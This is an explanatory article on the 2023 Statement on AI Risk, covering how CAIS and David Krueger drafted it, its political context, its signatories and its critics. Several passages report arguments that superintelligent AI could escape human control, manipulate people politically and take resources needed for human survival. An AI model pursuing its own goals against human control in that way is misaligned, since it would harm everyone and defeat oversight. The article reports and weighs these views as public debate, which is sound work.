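# The 2023 Statement on AI Risk: how it was written and who signed it

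## What is the Statement on AI Risk, and what was happening when it appeared?

The Statement on AI Risk is a single 22-word sentence about artificial intelligence (AI) that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Hundreds of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

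"Extinction" here means that every human being dies. People who work on the subject also use the broader term "existential risk", which also covers permanent and drastic losses short of extinction, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Politicians and journalists used both terms in 2023, often without distinguishing them. "Societal-scale risk" is CAIS's term for a harm large enough to affect a whole society.

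### CAIS, Dan Hendrycks and David Krueger

Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in 2022. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives its mission as reducing societal-scale risk from AI through research, advocacy and "field-building", meaning efforts to bring more people into the field. CAIS was small, and a later Time profile of Hendrycks put its staff at more than a dozen.

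Hendrycks, the director, had a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, and was still in his twenties. He told Time that competitive pressure was the largest risk factor in AI, and that he worried more about rivalry between militaries than between companies. He put the chance of a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity at 80% if an international arms race in AI began. By then he was also safety adviser to xAI, the company Elon Musk launched in July 2023, for a salary of $1 a year and no equity.

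David Krueger, who had the idea for the statement, was a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge at the time and is now a professor in Montreal. He later told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that in 2012 he watched Hinton's online lectures on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. He concluded that deep learning might lead within a few decades to superintelligent AI, meaning systems much smarter than people in all areas. He was already worried that such systems could cause human extinction when he went to Montreal to study under Bengio.

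He also summarized the argument for the committee. Companies are trying to build superintelligent systems, and nobody knows how to control one. Developers instead try to give the systems the goals they want, but they can do this only approximately. A small error might then lead a superintelligent system to take resources that people need to survive and use them for its own ends.

### March to May 2023

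On 14 March 2023, less than four months after releasing its chatbot ChatGPT, OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported the release in Fortune the same day. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the pause letter, more than a thousand technologists and researchers asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, another nonprofit, dates the letter 22 March, but it became public only around the 29th.

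On 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised AI risk at a White House press briefing. He asked first about the pause letter, then about a starker warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long studied the dangers of advanced AI. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quoted Yudkowsky as writing that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI in anything like current circumstances was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Doocy read out those last words and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she would agree that this did not sound good.

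Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed. According to the White House's transcript for that day, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she called his delivery "quite something". Doocy asked again, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She answered that the government had "a comprehensive process in place", added, "We are taking this very seriously", and thanked him "for the drama". The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic" and returned to Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist whom Russia had just detained.

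The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, published the week after the statement, said that Jean-Pierre had "laughed at the notion of extinction risks from AI". That is harsher than the transcript supports, since her remark was about the reporter's manner and she said the administration took AI seriously. Still, nobody in the room treated human extinction as an ordinary policy question.

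Hinton, who was 75, announced his departure from Google on 1 May. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which he said had "acted very responsibly". Most of the dangers he named that day were near-term. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) lists convincing fakes, lost jobs and misuse by "bad actors". But he also said he no longer believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He was blunter at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that month. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* quotes him as saying that AI might "keep us around for a while to keep the power stations running", but perhaps not after that.

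Three days after Hinton's announcement, Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden dropped by. The White House (2023) account of the meeting listed risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but did not mention extinction. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, the New York Times report on the statement, Roose (2023) wrote that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also attended a meeting with Biden and Harris that month, but Hassabis is not on the official list of participants for 4 May.

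Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May and proposed that the government license and test AI models above some threshold of capability. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quotes Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggests to him, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and Altman replies about jobs.

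Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong "it can go quite wrong". He did not use the word "extinction" in either answer, but the one-sentence statement that appeared two weeks later with his signature did.

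OpenAI was more direct in writing. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), posted on 22 May, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote of "the possibility of existential risk". They thought it conceivable that AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and said the largest projects would probably need an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They did not want development to stop, and argued that stopping it would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail.

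On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all three of whom would soon sign the statement. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". Sunak's office had therefore already mentioned existential threats from AI in an official text when the statement appeared, six days after the meeting.

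### Why researchers had kept quiet

Above the statement, CAIS printed a short preamble that was not part of the sentence people signed. CAIS wrote there that many people were by then discussing the risks of AI, but that it could still be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones.

Krueger told the Canadian committee that for most of his time in the field, the risk of human extinction from AI was "a taboo topic", and researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. He thought this had set back the public discussion by years. On the day of the release, Hendrycks told Roose that people, even within AI, wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when in fact many had such worries and would express them in private. He said signing was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

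Krueger and Hendrycks both had an interest in having earlier silence seen as fear rather than disagreement. Krueger started the statement, had by his own account been raising the subject at every chance for over a decade, and was asking the committee for an international slowdown or pause. Hendrycks ran the organisation that was promoting the statement that day. In these remarks, neither named a researcher who had lost a post or a grant by speaking out. Krueger was also speaking from memory, some time afterwards, and placed the release of ChatGPT in 2023 instead of November 2022.

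His testimony also suggests that some researchers were quiet because they had not considered the danger, rather than because of a taboo. When he first entered the field, he hoped that the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but he found that "nobody was really thinking about it". Hinton said he had thought that machines smarter than people were decades away, and he spoke up after he changed his mind. Other researchers disagreed about the danger. Roose reported that sceptics thought the technology was too immature to pose an existential threat, and that biased and incorrect answers were the more pressing problem.

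The evidence for a taboo is real but thin. The signatures support part of what Hendrycks said, because hundreds of people signed, far more than a handful. But they don't show how long each person had been worried or what had kept them from saying so. The scenes in Washington also fit the account, though they involve reporters and senators, not scientists with careers to protect. Hinton's stated reason for leaving Google is stronger evidence. He wanted to speak without weighing the effect on his employer, a milder motive for silence than fear of punishment, but one with some of the same effect.

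CAIS's remedy was to create what it called "common knowledge" of how many experts took the severe risks seriously. In philosophy and game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. CAIS did not spell out its reasoning, but it is easy to reconstruct. If many researchers worry about extinction but each believes that hardly anyone else does, each stays silent to avoid looking foolish and takes the others' silence as confirmation. Private conversations help only a little, because two people who confide in each other still know nothing about the rest. A researcher who reads a public list of names learns that respected colleagues share the worry, and also that everyone else in the field can see the same list. This was a sensible way to reveal researchers' private worries if Hendrycks was right about them. If most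 researchers were quiet because they were unconvinced, a list could still make the worry more respectable, but there was less hidden agreement to reveal.

### The release and the first reactions

The statement was released on a web page with the preamble, the sentence and the names beneath it. CAIS issued a press release with it on 30 May, under a headline that put the "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". This is a stronger claim than the one people had signed, which was about how much priority the risk should get. Someone who thought that AI was much less likely than nuclear war to kill everyone could still sign the statement, and would have reason to object to the headline. CAIS also wrote that the coalition was "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, although the signatures show only that the signatories think so. As a sign of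 public feeling, CAIS cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future.

Hendrycks repeatedly compared AI to nuclear weapons. He said in the press release that people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before they built the atomic bomb, and that the world had since managed to cooperate on nuclear risk. STV News quoted him comparing the present to the 1930s, when scientists could urge caution even though "we haven't quite developed the bomb yet". In the press release he also named malicious use and misinformation as nearer risks to deal with at the same time, and he told reporters that regulators could manage these "urgent, ongoing harms" as well. The New York Times published Roose's report the same day, and CAIS's newsletter a week later listed CNN, Fox News, Bloomberg and the BBC among the other outlets that had covered the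 statement.

Governments responded within days, in general terms. Sunak shared the statement on Twitter with the comment "The government is looking very carefully at this", and told broadcasters that he wanted to reassure people who had read about an existential risk. A reporter raised it at the White House on 31 May, according to *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), but got the name of CAIS wrong and put the number of signatories at a dozen. John Kirby, the spokesman for the National Security Council, replied that AI held both promise and peril, mentioned the meeting with the chief executives, and said "we're taking this extremely seriously", but did not use the word extinction. Jean-Pierre, when asked about the statement, said that the country had to mitigate the risks of AI before it could seize the opportunities. On 1 June Biden told a graduation ceremony that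 some scientists were "very worried" that AI could "overtake human thinking", but the Washington Examiner quoted him attributing this to a meeting with eight AI scientists in the Oval Office, not to the statement.

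## Who wrote it, and why is it one sentence about extinction?

### Krueger's idea and CAIS's text

The idea of a single sentence came from outside the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). According to CAIS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, David Krueger proposed it, instead of a longer letter, to draw broader consensus. Krueger testified to the Canadian committee that he "initiated" the statement, and he used the same word in an online forum while asking for donations to Evitable, his new nonprofit. CAIS named itself as the writer in its newsletter a week after the release.

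These accounts are consistent if Krueger proposed the form and CAIS settled the wording. Krueger had a reason to stress his role when he was raising money, but CAIS had little to gain by crediting an outsider, so its FAQ is better evidence than his own account. The public heard little of this on the day the statement was released. CAIS left Krueger out of its press release, and its web page lists him as one signatory among hundreds. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press described him as an academic who "helped push for the letter".

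It is less clear who chose the 22 words. Krueger has talked about his role on the podcast For Humanity, but neither he nor Hendrycks seems to have written an account of the drafting. Roose reported that a few prominent experts, including Hinton, saw the statement first, and that it then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed. He did not say whether any of these people asked for changes.

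Krueger's thinking at the time is easier to trace. *Facing AI extinction*, his April 2023 comment in New Scientist, began with the laughter at the White House and asked why so many AI researchers dismissed the danger. He thought the main reasons were cultural and historical. By 2012, after several waves of hype had come to nothing, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had turned to narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. In his experience, the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.

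He argued that AI systems could outcompete humans for resources, just as humans used their intelligence to outcompete other species, many of which died out. AI systems could also displace humans economically and, through manipulation, politically. He did not think letting people decide which systems to deploy would help much, because many might use a system that was almost certain to bring them enormous wealth and power, despite a 1 per cent risk that it would break free and kill everyone. He added that no safe experiment can settle whether a system would do this.

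If Krueger was right that researchers ignored the argument because it came from outsiders, repeating it would achieve little, and a list of respected insiders might achieve more. The statement supplied such a list a month later, though Krueger did not describe it in those terms.

### Why brevity helps

Hendrycks wanted experts to be able to sign even if they disagreed about which risks were most likely or what to do about them. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) quotes his worry that with a longer text "people might object to small details". He also had readers in mind, telling Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because a long list "dilutes the message".

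Some arithmetic shows how quickly details can cost signatures. As an illustration, suppose that 90% of experts accept any one claim, and that accepting one claim makes an expert no more or less likely to accept another. The share who accept all of *n* claims is then 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times:

- One claim: 90%
- Ten claims: about 35%
- Thirty claims: about 4%

Out of 1,000 experts, 900 could sign the one-claim text without reservation, but only about 42 could sign the text with thirty.

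The example exaggerates the loss, partly because it treats opinions as independent. An expert who thinks AI could cause extinction is more likely than others to think that governments should regulate it. If the same 900 people accepted every claim, the longer text would lose nobody. People also sign texts they only partly agree with, as FLI acknowledged about the pause letter, and a concrete demand may attract some who would not bother to sign a general expression of concern. But Hendrycks is still right that every extra claim gives somebody a reason to refuse.

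The drawback of such a short text is that, unlike a detailed plan, it didn't show governments what the signatories wanted them to do. Hendrycks told a colleague of Meyer's that he hoped the statement would inspire "additional thought on policies" that could reduce the risks.

### The preamble and the cost of speaking

CAIS explained the statement in a 78-word preamble, more than three times as long as the statement. The preamble begins with the "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" that people were already discussing. It refers to "most severe risks" but does not use the word "extinction". People signed only the statement, so someone who doubted the preamble's suggestion that researchers were afraid to speak could still sign.

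Publishing the list of signatories serves CAIS's stated aim of creating common knowledge. Collecting the names beforehand also helps because nobody wants to go first. Suppose a hundred researchers would each voice their worry if fifty respected colleagues did too. None would start if they had to speak one at a time, but an organiser can gather their names privately and publish them all together. It is also harder to single out one researcher for ridicule when Hinton and Bengio have signed the same statement.

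CAIS did not set out this reasoning, but its director, Hendrycks, suggested something similar when he told O'Brien that "we had to get people to sort of come out of the closet". Krueger, who also spoke to O'Brien, said that people used to mock his concerns, and that some scientists hesitated because they did not want to seem to be suggesting "consciousness or AI doing something magic". The statement's brevity helped here too, because signatories did not have to defend any particular account of how AI would become dangerous.

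CAIS announced the statement on the forum LessWrong in *Statement on AI Extinction*, writing that it hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss in public without seeming extreme. One signatory later commented there that the statement had done so. This person almost always showed a slide with the text and some of the names when giving talks to charities, business leaders and officials. That is one supporter's opinion, but a speaker can use the list this way to show an audience that other people share the worry.

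### How it differed from the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had published a much longer text, the pause letter, two months earlier. According to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign.

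| | Pause letter | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Almost 600 words, plus notes | 22 words, plus the unsigned preamble |
| Demand | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and build up AI governance | Make reducing the risk a global priority |
| Deadline | Pause immediately, for at least six months | None |
| Risks named | Propaganda, job losses, nonhuman minds that replace people, loss of control of civilization | Extinction |
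| Addressee | AI labs, then governments if the labs did not act quickly | Nobody in particular |
| Company heads who signed | Elon Musk, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Mostaque |
| Common criticisms | Hype, distraction from present harms, an unclear threshold, rivals catching up | Vagueness, distraction from present harms, no demands on companies |

Along with the pause, the Future of Life Institute called in its letter for shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It also listed seven governance measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-generated material and legal liability for harm. A reader could share the institute's worry and still object to any of these.

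Many objected to the pause itself. FLI had to explain what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and suggested measuring it by the amount of computation used in training. It also had to reassure those who feared other countries would catch up that six months was too short for that. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer remarked that the 22-word statement hardly has more nuance, but it "gets rid of that contentious pause business altogether".

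The statement had much more support from leaders at large AI companies than the pause letter did. Fortune (2023) named Musk, Mostaque and Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, a smaller AI lab, among the letter's early signatories. O'Brien reported that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign the letter and rejected its call for a voluntary pause. The statement had the support of OpenAI's chief executive, Microsoft's chief technology and science officers, the head of Google DeepMind and two executives who led Google's policy work on AI. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the best-known names on the pause letter, were not among the statement's signatories.

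Still, the two texts shared supporters. Bengio signed the pause letter on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded, and he signed the statement two months later. Russell and Mostaque also signed both. The Center for AI Safety list also includes Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead FLI. For these people, signing the statement did not mean withdrawing the demand for a pause.

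Critics accused both groups of drawing attention away from harms that AI was already causing. The linguist Emily Bender tweeted that people should worry about the "real harms" done by companies, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The complaint fits the statement better than FLI's pause letter, which mentioned propaganda and jobs. CAIS acknowledged other risks only in the preamble and in its publicity. Hendrycks answered that society could deal with both, and the statement is consistent with that, but because it names only extinction, it gives governments no reason to work on other harms from AI.

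Leaving out the pause also drew a new objection. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) asked why companies would release and keep improving a technology they feared so gravely. If they were that worried, she wrote, "maybe it's time to put the brakes on". FLI had asked for a pause in March. CAIS had gained the company heads by dropping that request, which left it open to the charge that their signatures committed them to nothing. Meyer suspected that this lack of commitment was much of what attracted them.

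### What the sentence asserts and what it omits

The signatories accepted that AI poses some risk of human extinction, that people can reduce this risk, and that doing so should be a high global priority. They did not say that it should be the highest priority or that anyone could eliminate the risk.

The statement gives no probability of extinction, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it. Even a much lower estimate could justify signing. A 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8 million deaths on average, without counting the future generations who would never be born.

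The statement also contains no date. Hendrycks told O'Brien that the worry was about future systems, not GPT-4 or ChatGPT as they then were. Readers had to learn this from interviews and press material, because the sentence refers simply to "AI". The pause letter was much more specific on this point, naming a model as its threshold.

The statement drew its sharpest criticism for not explaining how AI could cause extinction. The Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, collected comments from academics in *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, complained there that the statement gave no scenario that could lead to the deaths of 8 billion people. He said that unemployment, misinformation and discrimination would certainly not do so, and that the burden was on those who wrote the statement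 to be more specific.

Other commenters in the collection filled in what the statement left out. Maria Liakata, of Queen Mary University of London, responded to the idea that AI might turn against people by itself, like the computer HAL 9000 in the film *2001*. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, of the University of Surrey, took the document to be mainly about people misusing AI and said it warned of chemical weapons and weapons targeting. Neither subject is in the statement or the preamble, so he may have had other CAIS material in mind.

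Hendrycks and Krueger did have scenarios to offer. In Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*, Hendrycks blamed an arms race to build ever more powerful systems that developers could not fully control or understand. He had also co-written a 2022 paper on existential risks from AI, which FLI cited in the pause letter. Krueger had set out his arguments in New Scientist, though he told O'Brien that he was "not wedded to some particular kind of risk". The search for agreement therefore explains the omission better than a lack of ideas does. Cristianini's complaint is still reasonable, because governments can't do much to prevent a disaster until someone tells them how it might happen, and the signatories had not agreed on an answer.

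The signatories had not agreed on a remedy either. Supporters of licensing, supporters of an international treaty and people who only wanted more money for research could all sign. Such a broad text can leave a signatory uneasy about who else has signed. Schneier (2023), a security expert who had signed, concluded in the blog post *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* two days after the release that he should learn not to sign group statements.

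### "Extinction", pandemics and nuclear war

The sentence specifies "extinction", a word with a plain meaning. "Catastrophe" could cover anything from a financial crash to a nuclear war, and "existential risk" is a technical term that many readers would need explained. In Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, Cristianini quoted the Encyclopaedia Britannica's definition of extinction, "the dying out or extermination of a species". When Altman appeared before the Senate, Blumenthal could suggest that Altman's fears for humanity's existence were really about jobs, but nobody could read the statement that way.

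Strictly speaking, the word "extinction" also leaves out some existential risks, such as AI leaving humanity alive but permanently powerless. A text about "existential risk" would have covered that fear directly.

Neither Hendrycks nor Krueger seems to have explained in print why they preferred "extinction". Krueger came closest on the day of the release, when he told O'Brien that of the many ways for things to go badly, "the one that is historically the most controversial is risk of extinction". Using the word people avoided would make sense if the purpose was to break a taboo, but this is an inference, since Krueger was describing the controversy and not the choice of wording. The audience may also have mattered. On LessWrong, where most readers knew the jargon, CAIS wrote "AI x-risk", short for existential risk, but it used "extinction" in the sentence meant for everyone. Krueger had equated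 the two terms in New Scientist, where he wrote of "human extinction risk (x-risk)".

The comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war show what sort of priority the signatories had in mind, since governments already spend money and negotiate with one another to prevent both. The Center for AI Safety's press release quoted Hendrycks on cooperation over nuclear risk. He also said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", so it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. He did not say that either point was the reason for choosing the comparisons.

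The comparisons are also less precise than they seem, because the sentence does not specify how much effort AI risk deserves. Someone who thinks governments neglect pandemics could fairly ask whether treating AI the same way would be enough.

The statement doesn't mention climate change, and Hendrycks and Krueger don't seem to have published an explanation for that either. One plausible reason is that Americans are deeply divided over climate change, so mentioning it could have lost the statement signatures or drawn it into another quarrel. Another is that nuclear weapons are a closer match, because a few companies build the most advanced AI and a disaster might come suddenly, whereas climate change is gradual and involves nearly everyone. Both reasons are inferences. CAIS did mention climate change in the newsletter that reported the statement, as an example of a problem in which everyone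 would gain from cooperating but each party is tempted not to. The words "such as" in the statement also leave room for other risks. Bill McKibben, one of the best-known writers on climate change, signed the statement and compared AI to climate change himself. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

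## Who signed, how were the names checked, and who did not sign?

### Recruiting the first signatories

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) collected the first signatures in private. Roose reported that Hinton and a few other prominent experts saw the statement before the large AI companies did. Vincent wrote in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, an article for the Australian broadcaster ABC, that CAIS had convinced "major industry players" to make their concerns public. Neither reporter explained who approached whom or how many people declined.

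The order of signing probably mattered, since an engineer at OpenAI could sign below Hinton without seeming like a crank. The first few experts didn't have that protection, though Hinton had already left Google and had little to lose.

After the statement was released, anyone could apply to sign it through a form on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) website. In a 2024 copy of the page, CAIS asks applicants for their name, work email address, job title and affiliation, and whether they are an AI scientist.

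### The people on the list

Roose wrote that more than 350 "executives, researchers and engineers working in A.I." had signed by 30 May. That number fits the Center for AI Safety's list, which had about 375 names the next day, but the description is too narrow. Many signatories were philosophers, physicists, lawyers or psychologists, and one was the pop singer Grimes.

The AI scientists gave the list most of its authority. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) noted that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the standard textbook on AI. Yoshua Bengio and Ian Goodfellow co-wrote the one on deep learning, and Andrew Barto co-wrote the one on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had worked on every version of GPT. CAIS also counted three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing,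 though Martin Hellman won his for cryptography rather than AI.

Krueger had complained that researchers dismissed worries about extinction as the ideas of ignorant outsiders. That description didn't fit the signatories who had written the field's textbooks. Still, skill in building AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting how those systems will affect the world, and nobody has a track record in predicting human extinction.

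Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, and so did many of their staff. As of October 2024, the Center for AI Safety's list included more than 60 people from Google DeepMind, about 30 from OpenAI and about 15 from Anthropic, together roughly a sixth of the names. Microsoft's signatories included its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Google's included James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Marian Croak, a vice president who worked on responsible AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Google's, Sundar Pichai, are not on the list, although both had been to the White House to discuss the risks of AI in the month the statement was published.

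DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) described most of the signatories as academics and businesspeople. Some of the academics worked in China. Ya-Qin Zhang was a dean at Tsinghua University, where Xianyuan Zhan was an assistant professor, and Yi Zeng directed a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Hendrycks told Vincent it was "a promising sign" that prominent experts from other nations recognised the risks, because reducing them would take global coordination. A week later the Center for AI Safety counted signatories from more than two dozen countries, including Russia, India, Pakistan and Brazil. But there were few Chinese signatories, none of them ran a large Chinese technology company, and they could not commit their government to anything.

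The signers also included specialists in the two risks that the statement compares with AI. Angela Kane had been the UN's high representative for disarmament, and Stephen Luby was a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford. The climate scientist Alan Robock and the climate writer Bill McKibben signed too. Their signatures are weak evidence that AI could kill everyone, since they don't specialize in AI. But they show that some people who had spent their careers on nuclear weapons or epidemics were willing to see AI listed alongside those risks.

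### Names added after the release

By October 2024 the list had grown to about 690 names, the latest total available. A Center for AI Safety (CAIS) page from January 2026 shows only the first 50 or so. The table gives examples of people who were on the list the day after the statement's release and people who were added later, with their positions as CAIS listed them.

| Group | On the list by 31 May 2023 | Added by October 2024 |
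|---|---|---|
| AI scientists at universities | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Barto | Moshe Vardi (Rice University) |
| AI companies | Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati (OpenAI); Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg (Google DeepMind); Dario and Daniela Amodei (Anthropic) | Wojciech Zaremba (OpenAI); Igor Babuschkin, Tony Wu (xAI) |
| Chinese institutions | Ya-Qin Zhang, Xianyuan Zhan, Yi Zeng | Hongwei Qin (SenseTime), Hongyi Zhang (ByteDance) |
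| Nuclear policy | Angela Kane, Carl Robichaud (Longview Philanthropy) | Allison Macfarlane (former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission), Andy Weber (former US assistant secretary of defense) |
| Pandemics | Stephen Luby | Tulio de Oliveira (Stellenbosch University) |
| Politics and public life | Audrey Tang (Taiwan's digital minister), Kersti Kaljulaid (former president of Estonia), Grimes | Bill Gates, Ted Lieu (US congressman), Baburam Bhattarai (former prime minister of Nepal) |

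Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, probably joined the list on or about 1 June. His name was not there on 31 May, and a LessWrong forum user who noticed that he had apparently signed linked to a CAIS tweet from 1 June. News reports from the day of the release therefore could not have named him as a signatory, although CAIS now lists him eighth.

It is less clear when Babuschkin and Wu, two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI, signed. Neither was on the list on 31 May 2023, and both were on it at some point in 2024. They are very unlikely to have been listed as co-founders of xAI before the company launched in July 2023. Hendrycks was an adviser to xAI, which may have helped secure their signatures, but there seems to be no account of how they came to sign.

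Some of the later signatories were journalists, including Brent Goff, the chief news anchor at DW, which had reported on the statement when it came out. At least one name seems to have come off the list. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who sits in the House of Lords, was on it on 31 May 2023 but not in October 2024, and CAIS gave no reason on the page.

These dates show when CAIS published a name, which could be some time after the person signed. The job titles can also be out of date. In January 2026, CAIS still listed Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist and Murati as its chief technology officer, though both left in 2024.

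### How CAIS checked the names

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had put names on the public list for its earlier pause letter before checking them all, and false signatures appeared. These included the names of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who said on Twitter that he had not signed. FLI then stopped displaying new names until its checks could catch up.

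CAIS checked names more carefully. It said in its press release that it had verified signatories "through email confirmation or personal contact". It emailed new signatories to confirm their addresses and warned them that it might also contact them to verify who they were.

The slow checks annoyed some supporters. Soon after the release, one complained on LessWrong that CAIS seemed to have published no new signatures since at least the day before the release. He had wanted to ask well-known people to sign, and thought they would be frustrated if their names did not appear. One person had already told him that the organisation seemed untrustworthy. He also thought the delay defeated part of the purpose, because few academics would ever work with Hinton or Russell, but they might well want to know which colleagues at their own university had signed.

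Someone helping the organisers replied that they had published some new names and were working around the clock on the rest. Before the launch, CAIS had built a system that required people to confirm a work email address, but some had overlooked the email, so CAIS made it more noticeable. Other submissions came from addresses that might not belong to the person named. CAIS also had to decide who met its "bar for name publication", because the organisers thought a minimum standard would give the list more authority. The supporter thanked the helper but still thought CAIS should have brought in more people, since public attention would soon fade.

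CAIS does not seem to have published the bar for being listed. The list includes software engineers and assistant professors whom few outsiders would know, so fame cannot have been the requirement, but it appears to include no doctoral students, who do much of the research in the field. A bar of this kind makes a list more impressive to journalists and ministers but less useful for creating common knowledge among researchers. A student who signed but was not listed would learn little about how many other students had signed.

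A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Statement on AI Extinction*, who had signed the pause letter too, thought the bar also made the list quicker to verify and less overwhelming to read, because it admitted only relevant public figures. No false name on the CAIS list seems to have come to light. CAIS checked identities but seems to have printed job details much as people typed them. For example, one professor's employer appears as the "Institut Polytechnique de Oaris".

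### Why the list is not a survey

Careful checks can confirm that 375 people signed, but not what share of experts agreed with the statement, because nobody outside CAIS knows how many people it asked. The published list would be the same whether CAIS approached 400 experts and almost all of them signed, or approached 4,000 and about nine in ten declined or never answered.

The signatories were also selected in other ways. Judging by the choice of Hinton, CAIS seems to have started with experts it expected to be sympathetic or influential. The text then spread through the companies. Only people who agreed with the statement had a reason to fill in the form, and CAIS then left out those who did not meet its standard for inclusion.

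Unlike the statement, a poll from the following month counted people who disagreed. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that 42% of the 119 chief executives surveyed at a Yale event thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. The other 58% said this could never happen and they were not worried. The poll is poor evidence about AI because the event was by invitation only and most of the executives ran ordinary businesses, such as Walmart and Coca-Cola.

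One LessWrong commenter thought that surveying the signatories on how likely they considered each risk would have had more impact than a petition. A survey would also have been more informative, and would have exposed disagreements that people could leave aside when signing a single sentence.

### Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Meta

LeCun's absence was the most conspicuous. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so newspapers that called the three the "godfathers" of AI had to explain why only two had signed. He was still not on the list in October 2024. The German news site Spiegel reported at the time that he had not wanted to sign any of the appeals about AI. This is the closest thing to a refusal by anyone prominent, but it does not show that CAIS asked him to sign.

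At a press event in Paris two weeks after the release, according to Taylor, he called the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he thought this was many years away. He described the idea that they would then take over as "a projection of human nature on machines", arguing that the desire to dominate is a human trait that an AI system need not have. People could still switch the system off at its data centre, he said, and developers who saw that a design was unsafe could decide not to build it.

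LeCun also compared the worry to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, so nobody could have answered, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. He thought human-level AI was in the same position, and that keeping research "under lock and key" would be a mistake.

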